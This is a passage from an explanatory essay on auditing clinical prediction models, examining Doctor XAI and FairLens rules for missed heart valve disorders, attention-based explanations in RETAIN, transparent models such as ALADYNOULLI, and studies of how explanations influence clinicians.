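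Training on synthetic patients usually improved fidelity over training on the real neighbours alone, for example from 0.81 to 0.89 in the full method with ten neighbours. The averages include exceptions, such as a fall from 0.69 to 0.47 with 30 neighbours and no hierarchy, although the paper describes the trend as consistent.

The paper's other measure, the "hit", is the share of the 272 categories on which the tree and the model agree for the chosen patient. Nearly all versions scored between 0.98 and 1.00. But the model predicts only ten categories per patient, so a tree that predicted none would agree with it on the other 262 and score 0.96, which is higher than the paper's lowest hit of 0.93.

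Fidelity also doesn't measure how well the model predicts. On MIMIC-III, Doctor AI's recall@10 was 0.350, while predicting each patient's most frequent past diagnoses reached 0.383. A tree that imitated Doctor AI perfectly would therefore give an accurate account of a model that did worse than this simple baseline at k = 10, though it did better at k = 20 and k = 30.

### Nineteen missed heart valve disorders

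For the group of older Asian patients, Panigutti and colleagues reduced Doctor AI's output to whether it predicted heart valve disorders. They ran Doctor XAI on the 19 cases where clinicians recorded the disorder but the model did not predict it. This produced 19 rules with an average of ten conditions each.

FairLens then merges the rules with GlocalX, which Setzu and colleagues published in 2021. GlocalX repeatedly combines similar rules, balancing the length of the list against how well it imitates the model. Setzu and colleagues designed it to turn many explanations of single predictions into one transparent model that imitates the black box. FairLens uses it only to summarise the misses, so the merged rules apply only to those cases.

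FairLens assigns the misses greedily to the five remaining rules. It starts with the rule that fits the most cases, then chooses the one that fits the most of those left.

| Conditions in the rule | Number of conditions | Misses assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) scores at most 0.25 | 1 | 13 |
| Atrial fibrillation, heart muscle disease, a skin lymphoma, past breast cancer and others score above a threshold, and aortic valve disorders score at most 0.25 | 11 | 5 |
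| Aortic valve disorders, kidney disease with high blood pressure and others score above a threshold | 9 | 1 |
| Atrial fibrillation scores at most 0.25, plus conditions on heart attacks, valve disorders and lung cancer | 6 | 0 |
| Atrial fibrillation, heart failure, gallstones and others score above a threshold | 13 | 0 |

FairLens translates the rules into sentences. According to its final report, the model misdiagnosed 13 patients "because" clinicians had not recorded atrial fibrillation at the last visit. This explanation is medically plausible, since atrial fibrillation and valve disease often occur together. A model could learn to use atrial fibrillation as a sign of valve disease and so miss valve disease in patients with a regular heartbeat.

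The other rules are harder to interpret. The six-condition rule is redundant, because any patient who fits it also fits the atrial fibrillation rule. The 11-condition rule requires, among other things, a rare skin lymphoma, past breast cancer, a do-not-resuscitate order and a past procedure to widen a heart artery. Five people in a group of only 286 visits are very unlikely to share all of these. Because FairLens groups consist of visits, the five cases are more likely to be five visits by one person, and the 19 "patients" are probably fewer than 19 people.

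The nine-condition rule includes a recorded aortic valve disorder, which is a heart valve disorder. At least one of the 19 misses was therefore a repeat event, which copying the patient's history would have predicted. An auditor should separate repeat events from first onsets before looking for an explanation, since the two kinds of miss probably have different causes. FairLens's translation of the rule also leaves out six of the nine conditions.

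The chart that FairLens shows the auditor before the rules could also mislead. It highlights two heart attack codes and a combined valve disorder as the most common among the missed patients. But the only rule with these codes requires low scores for them, and patients who never had the codes also meet that requirement. The chart probably counts patients who meet it, most of whom may never have had a heart attack.

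### Testing the atrial fibrillation rule

The rule fits 13 of the 19 misses, or 68%. To interpret this figure, the auditor needs to know how often the rule also fits visits where the model was right. Suppose Doctor AI correctly predicted heart valve disorders at 41 other visits in the group. The table shows two invented possibilities.

| Visits with a heart valve disorder | Missed by the model | Found by the model, case A | Found by the model, case B |
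|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 41 | 41 |
| Rule applies | 13 (68%) | 28 (68%) | 10 (24%) |

In case A, the rule describes older patients in general, most of whom have no recent code for atrial fibrillation, so it doesn't explain the errors. In case B, it separates misses from correct predictions. Panigutti and colleagues report how many misses each rule fits but not how many correct predictions, so either case could be true. The sample is also only 19 misses, and even if all were independent, the margin of error around 68% would run from about 46% to 85%.

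A rule that separates the errors may not explain why one group has more of them. Suppose the model finds 80% of valve disorders in patients with atrial fibrillation and 40% in those without, whatever their ethnicity. If half the valve patients in one group have atrial fibrillation, the model finds 60% of that group's cases. If only a quarter have it in another group, the model finds 50%. The ten-point gap then comes from differences in how often valve patients have atrial fibrillation, or how often clinicians record it. The auditor has to run the same analysis on other groups, such as White patients over 65, to find this out.

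#### Scores and their translation

FairLens's sentences do not always match the scores in the rules. A score above 0.25 seems to mean that the code appeared at the last visit, but a code that appeared only at the second-to-last and third-to-last visits scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375.

| Condition | FairLens's translation | What the score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic valve disorders above 0.25 | At the last visit | At the last visit, or at the one before and at least one earlier visit |
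| Atrial fibrillation above 0.5 | At the last visit | At the last visit and at least one earlier visit |
| Skin lymphoma above 0.0005 | In the last three visits | In roughly the last ten visits |
| Past breast cancer above 0.004 | In the last three visits | In roughly the last seven visits |

The main rule has a similar problem, because a patient with atrial fibrillation at the second-to-last and third-to-last visits, but not at the last, fits FairLens's sentence but not the rule. Tree software usually places a threshold halfway between two values in the training data, so 0.25 may be the midpoint between 0 (never coded) and 0.5 (coded only at the last visit). If so, the threshold has no medical meaning. An auditor should list the patterns of visits that satisfy each condition instead of relying on FairLens's sentence.

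#### Errors without outcomes

A more basic problem is that the tree learns from synthetic patients, who have no next visit. FairLens defines an error as a code that appears in either the prediction or the record but not in both. The software can check this for real patients, but when it creates a synthetic patient by deleting someone's fluid disorders, there is no record of a next visit to compare with the model's prediction.

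The software could assume that a synthetic patient has the same outcome as the missed patient, in this case a heart valve disorder. Every failure to predict the disorder would then count as an error, and the tree would learn when the model predicts valve disorders, just as it would from the predictions alone. The rule describes what makes the model give a low score, and it could look the same for a patient with healthy valves whose low score was correct.

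Explaining the errors requires real outcomes. An auditor could take every audited visit at which clinicians recorded a heart valve disorder, label each as found or missed by the model, and fit a second, simple model that predicts this label from past codes, the number of earlier visits and the patient group. This method uses no synthetic patients and compares misses with correct predictions. Including patients from all groups would provide far more cases than the 19 misses in one group.

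The auditor can also test the atrial fibrillation explanation directly. For each of the 13 misses, they add code 427.31 to the last visit, query the model again and check whether heart valve disorders appear among its 30 most probable categories. They also remove the code from histories where the model was right, and repeat the test with another common code as a control. If only the atrial fibrillation code changes the predictions, the model relies on it. This takes a few dozen queries and needs no decision tree. Panigutti and colleagues list a related method, explanation by counterfactual examples, as future work.

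Doctor XAI's rules can also change from run to run because it generates synthetic patients at random. Panigutti (2022), in *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications*, calls this instability an open problem and considers several remedies. Generating many sets of synthetic patients and merging the results takes longer, using only real neighbours lowers fidelity, and altering patients in a compressed representation makes the method harder to understand. An auditor can at least repeat the analysis 20 times and count how often the atrial fibrillation rule reappears.

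### Attention as a built-in explanation

Some models produce an explanation as part of the prediction. RETAIN, which Choi and colleagues published in 2016, uses two recurrent networks that read the visits from latest to earliest. One gives each visit i a weight αᵢ, and the weights add up to one. The other gives the visit a list of weights βᵢ between −1 and 1, one for each position of the embedding. If eₖ is the embedding of code k and w holds the output weights for a disease, the code's contribution to the disease's score is

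αᵢ × w · (βᵢ ∘ eₖ)

For example, if α is 0.6, w is (2, 1), β is (0.5, −0.2) and the embedding is (0.7, 0.3), the contribution is 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.06) = 0.384. The contributions of all codes at all visits, plus a constant, add up exactly to the score that the model converts into a probability. A clinician can therefore rank the codes by their contribution to the score, which is not possible with Doctor AI.

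The sum is exact, but it does not predict how the score would change if a code were deleted. The two networks calculate α and β from the whole history, so deleting the code would also change the weights of the other codes. The score might fall by much more or much less than 0.384.

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether attention weights explain predictions at all. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks on text and found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that training fixes how a network calculates its weights, so they cannot vary freely for each text. Finding other weights that give the same answer for one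 text therefore does not prove that the real weights are meaningless.

The weights are useful in an audit because they show which codes the network combined, but they may not explain its prediction. An auditor can test this by deleting the highly weighted codes and querying the model again. If the prediction barely changes, the weights are a poor explanation for that patient. A hospital can see the weights only if the vendor's software displays them.

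In the Doctor XAI paper, Panigutti and colleagues cite research against using attention as an explanation. But in a second test of FairLens, they used attention weights as the explanation for a model that assigns codes to clinical notes. FairLens accepts explainers that use attention and ones that don't, so an auditor needs to know which kind produced the rules.

### Transparent models

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that medicine and other critical fields should use models that people can read directly. In Panigutti's summary of the argument, people choose black boxes by default because they wrongly expect them to be more accurate, when careful work on the data often produces a transparent model that performs as well. With a post-hoc explanation, users must also trust both the black box and a second model that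 imitates it, and the second model can mislead them.

In Doctor XAI, for example, the tree that imitates the model has a best average fidelity of 0.89, so it gets roughly one in nine of the model's listed categories wrong, and a user cannot tell which. If the tree always matched the model, it could replace the black box.

Panigutti replies that explanations help developers find faults, and that what developers learn may help them build a transparent model. An equally accurate transparent model is not guaranteed to exist for a given task, and finding one may be hard. An outside auditor cannot replace a vendor's secret model, so Panigutti considers post-hoc explanation the only way to audit it. Panigutti agrees, though, that these methods have serious problems that must be solved before hospitals use them, and the FairLens paper calls transparency by design the ideal where it is possible.

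An auditor can check a secret model without a surrogate tree by comparing recall between groups, comparing the cases the model missed with those it found, and editing patients' histories and querying the model again. The claim that there is no other way to audit such a model therefore goes too far. Doctor XAI may still help by suggesting which of several thousand codes to edit.

The accuracy lost by using a transparent model depends on the task. In the Stanford study of office visits, logistic regression came within 0.01 AUROC of the random forests, a small loss in exchange for weights that anyone can read. For heart failure among patients aged 45 or over, the best simple model scored about 0.07 lower than RAVEN.

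Doctor XAI can only approximate what drives a prediction, whereas a hospital that could read the model's weights would see how strongly it relies on atrial fibrillation to predict valve disease. The weights alone would not show why errors concentrate in one group, because that also depends on who has atrial fibrillation and whose valve disease clinicians record. The hospital would still need to compare predictions with outcomes.

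#### ALADYNOULLI

*Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes ALADYNOULLI, a model that tries to combine readable structure with predictions for 348 diseases. It uses past diagnoses, age and inherited risk. Sarah Urbut and colleagues published the model in *Nature* and applied it to more than 683,000 people in the UK Biobank, the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Boston and the US research programme All of Us.

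It describes each patient as a mixture of "signatures", which are patterns of diseases that tend to occur together. The probability of disease d is

P(d) = Σₖ θₖ φₖ(d)

where θₖ is the patient's weight on signature k and φₖ(d) is the probability of the disease under that signature. Both can change with age. Suppose a patient has weights of 0.5 on a cardiovascular signature, 0.2 on a metabolic one and 0.3 on the rest, and that the probabilities of a heart attack under these are 2%, 0.5% and 0.1%. The patient's risk is 1% + 0.1% + 0.03% = 1.13%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the cardiovascular signature. This breakdown is the model's actual calculation, so there is no imitation to check.

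ALADYNOULLI recovered 21 signatures according to ASCO AI in Oncology, though Dana-Farber's *Clinical Risk-Assessment Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient Data* gives the number as 20. The signatures' make-up was largely the same in the three populations, with a median overlap of 80%. For breast cancer within one year, the model had an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.549 for the Gail model, an established risk calculator. The Gail model is a weak baseline here because its developers designed it for longer periods, and one-year predictions can benefit from tests that doctors have already ordered. According to Dana-Farber, ALADYNOULLI was also more accurate than three standard cardiovascular risk scores over ten years.

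Giovanni Parmigiani, one of the senior researchers, contrasts the curated signatures with deep learning "black boxes". The signatures are easier to interpret than RAVEN's 144 million parameters, and Mass General Brigham stresses that they can also show differences between two patients with the same diagnosis. But a signature shows only which diseases occur together in the records, not why. If clinicians underdiagnose heart disease in one group, its patients will have too little weight on the cardiovascular signature, and the explanation will look just as clear. Genetic risk scores may also add inequality, because they tend to be less accurate for people whose ancestry is rare in the studies used to build them.

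### How explanations affect the people who read them

A correct explanation can still lead to worse decisions. Panigutti tested Doctor XAI's explanations online with 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. For each of two patients, participants read the history and estimated the risk of a heart attack, then saw Doctor AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. For only one of the two patients, they also saw which codes, present or absent, had influenced the prediction.

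The study measured how far people moved towards the model's answer:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's answer − first estimate|

The model's answer was always 100%, so someone who moved from 40% to 59% covered 19 of the 60 points to that answer, a weight of 0.32. The median weight was 0 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, a significant difference. Participants' stated trust in the system, intention to use it and confidence in their estimates did not differ significantly.

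This shows that the explanations influenced people, but not that the influence was justified. The study used only patients for whom the model had correctly predicted a heart attack, so moving towards the model's answer was always right. The study could not show whether an explanation would help someone reject a wrong prediction.

It therefore matters more what happens when the model is wrong, which a study in *Nature Medicine* examined for photographs of skin conditions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made lay people rely more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone. Primary care physicians were harder to mislead. AI advice improved their accuracy by 17.7% with an explanation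 and 25.8% without one. This difference was not significant, but with explanations their confidence better matched whether they were right.

Diagnosing a photograph differs from judging rules about coded histories, but the results still matter for who should read FairLens's output. The auditor that Panigutti and colleagues have in mind, such as the head of a hospital's IT department, may not know much about heart valve disease. A rule that links missed valve disease to atrial fibrillation sounds reasonable even if it doesn't separate the misses from the correct predictions. A cardiologist should therefore read the rules alongside the auditor.

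How an explanation is presented matters too. In *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues separate extracting an explanation from presenting it to users, and point out that researchers have neglected presentation. When Panigutti and colleagues published FairLens, they still planned to test it with a panel of experts. That test could include decoy rules, which the software would build from randomly chosen visits instead of the model's errors. If the experts found the decoys as convincing as the real rules, the real rules would be making them more confident without informing them about the errors.
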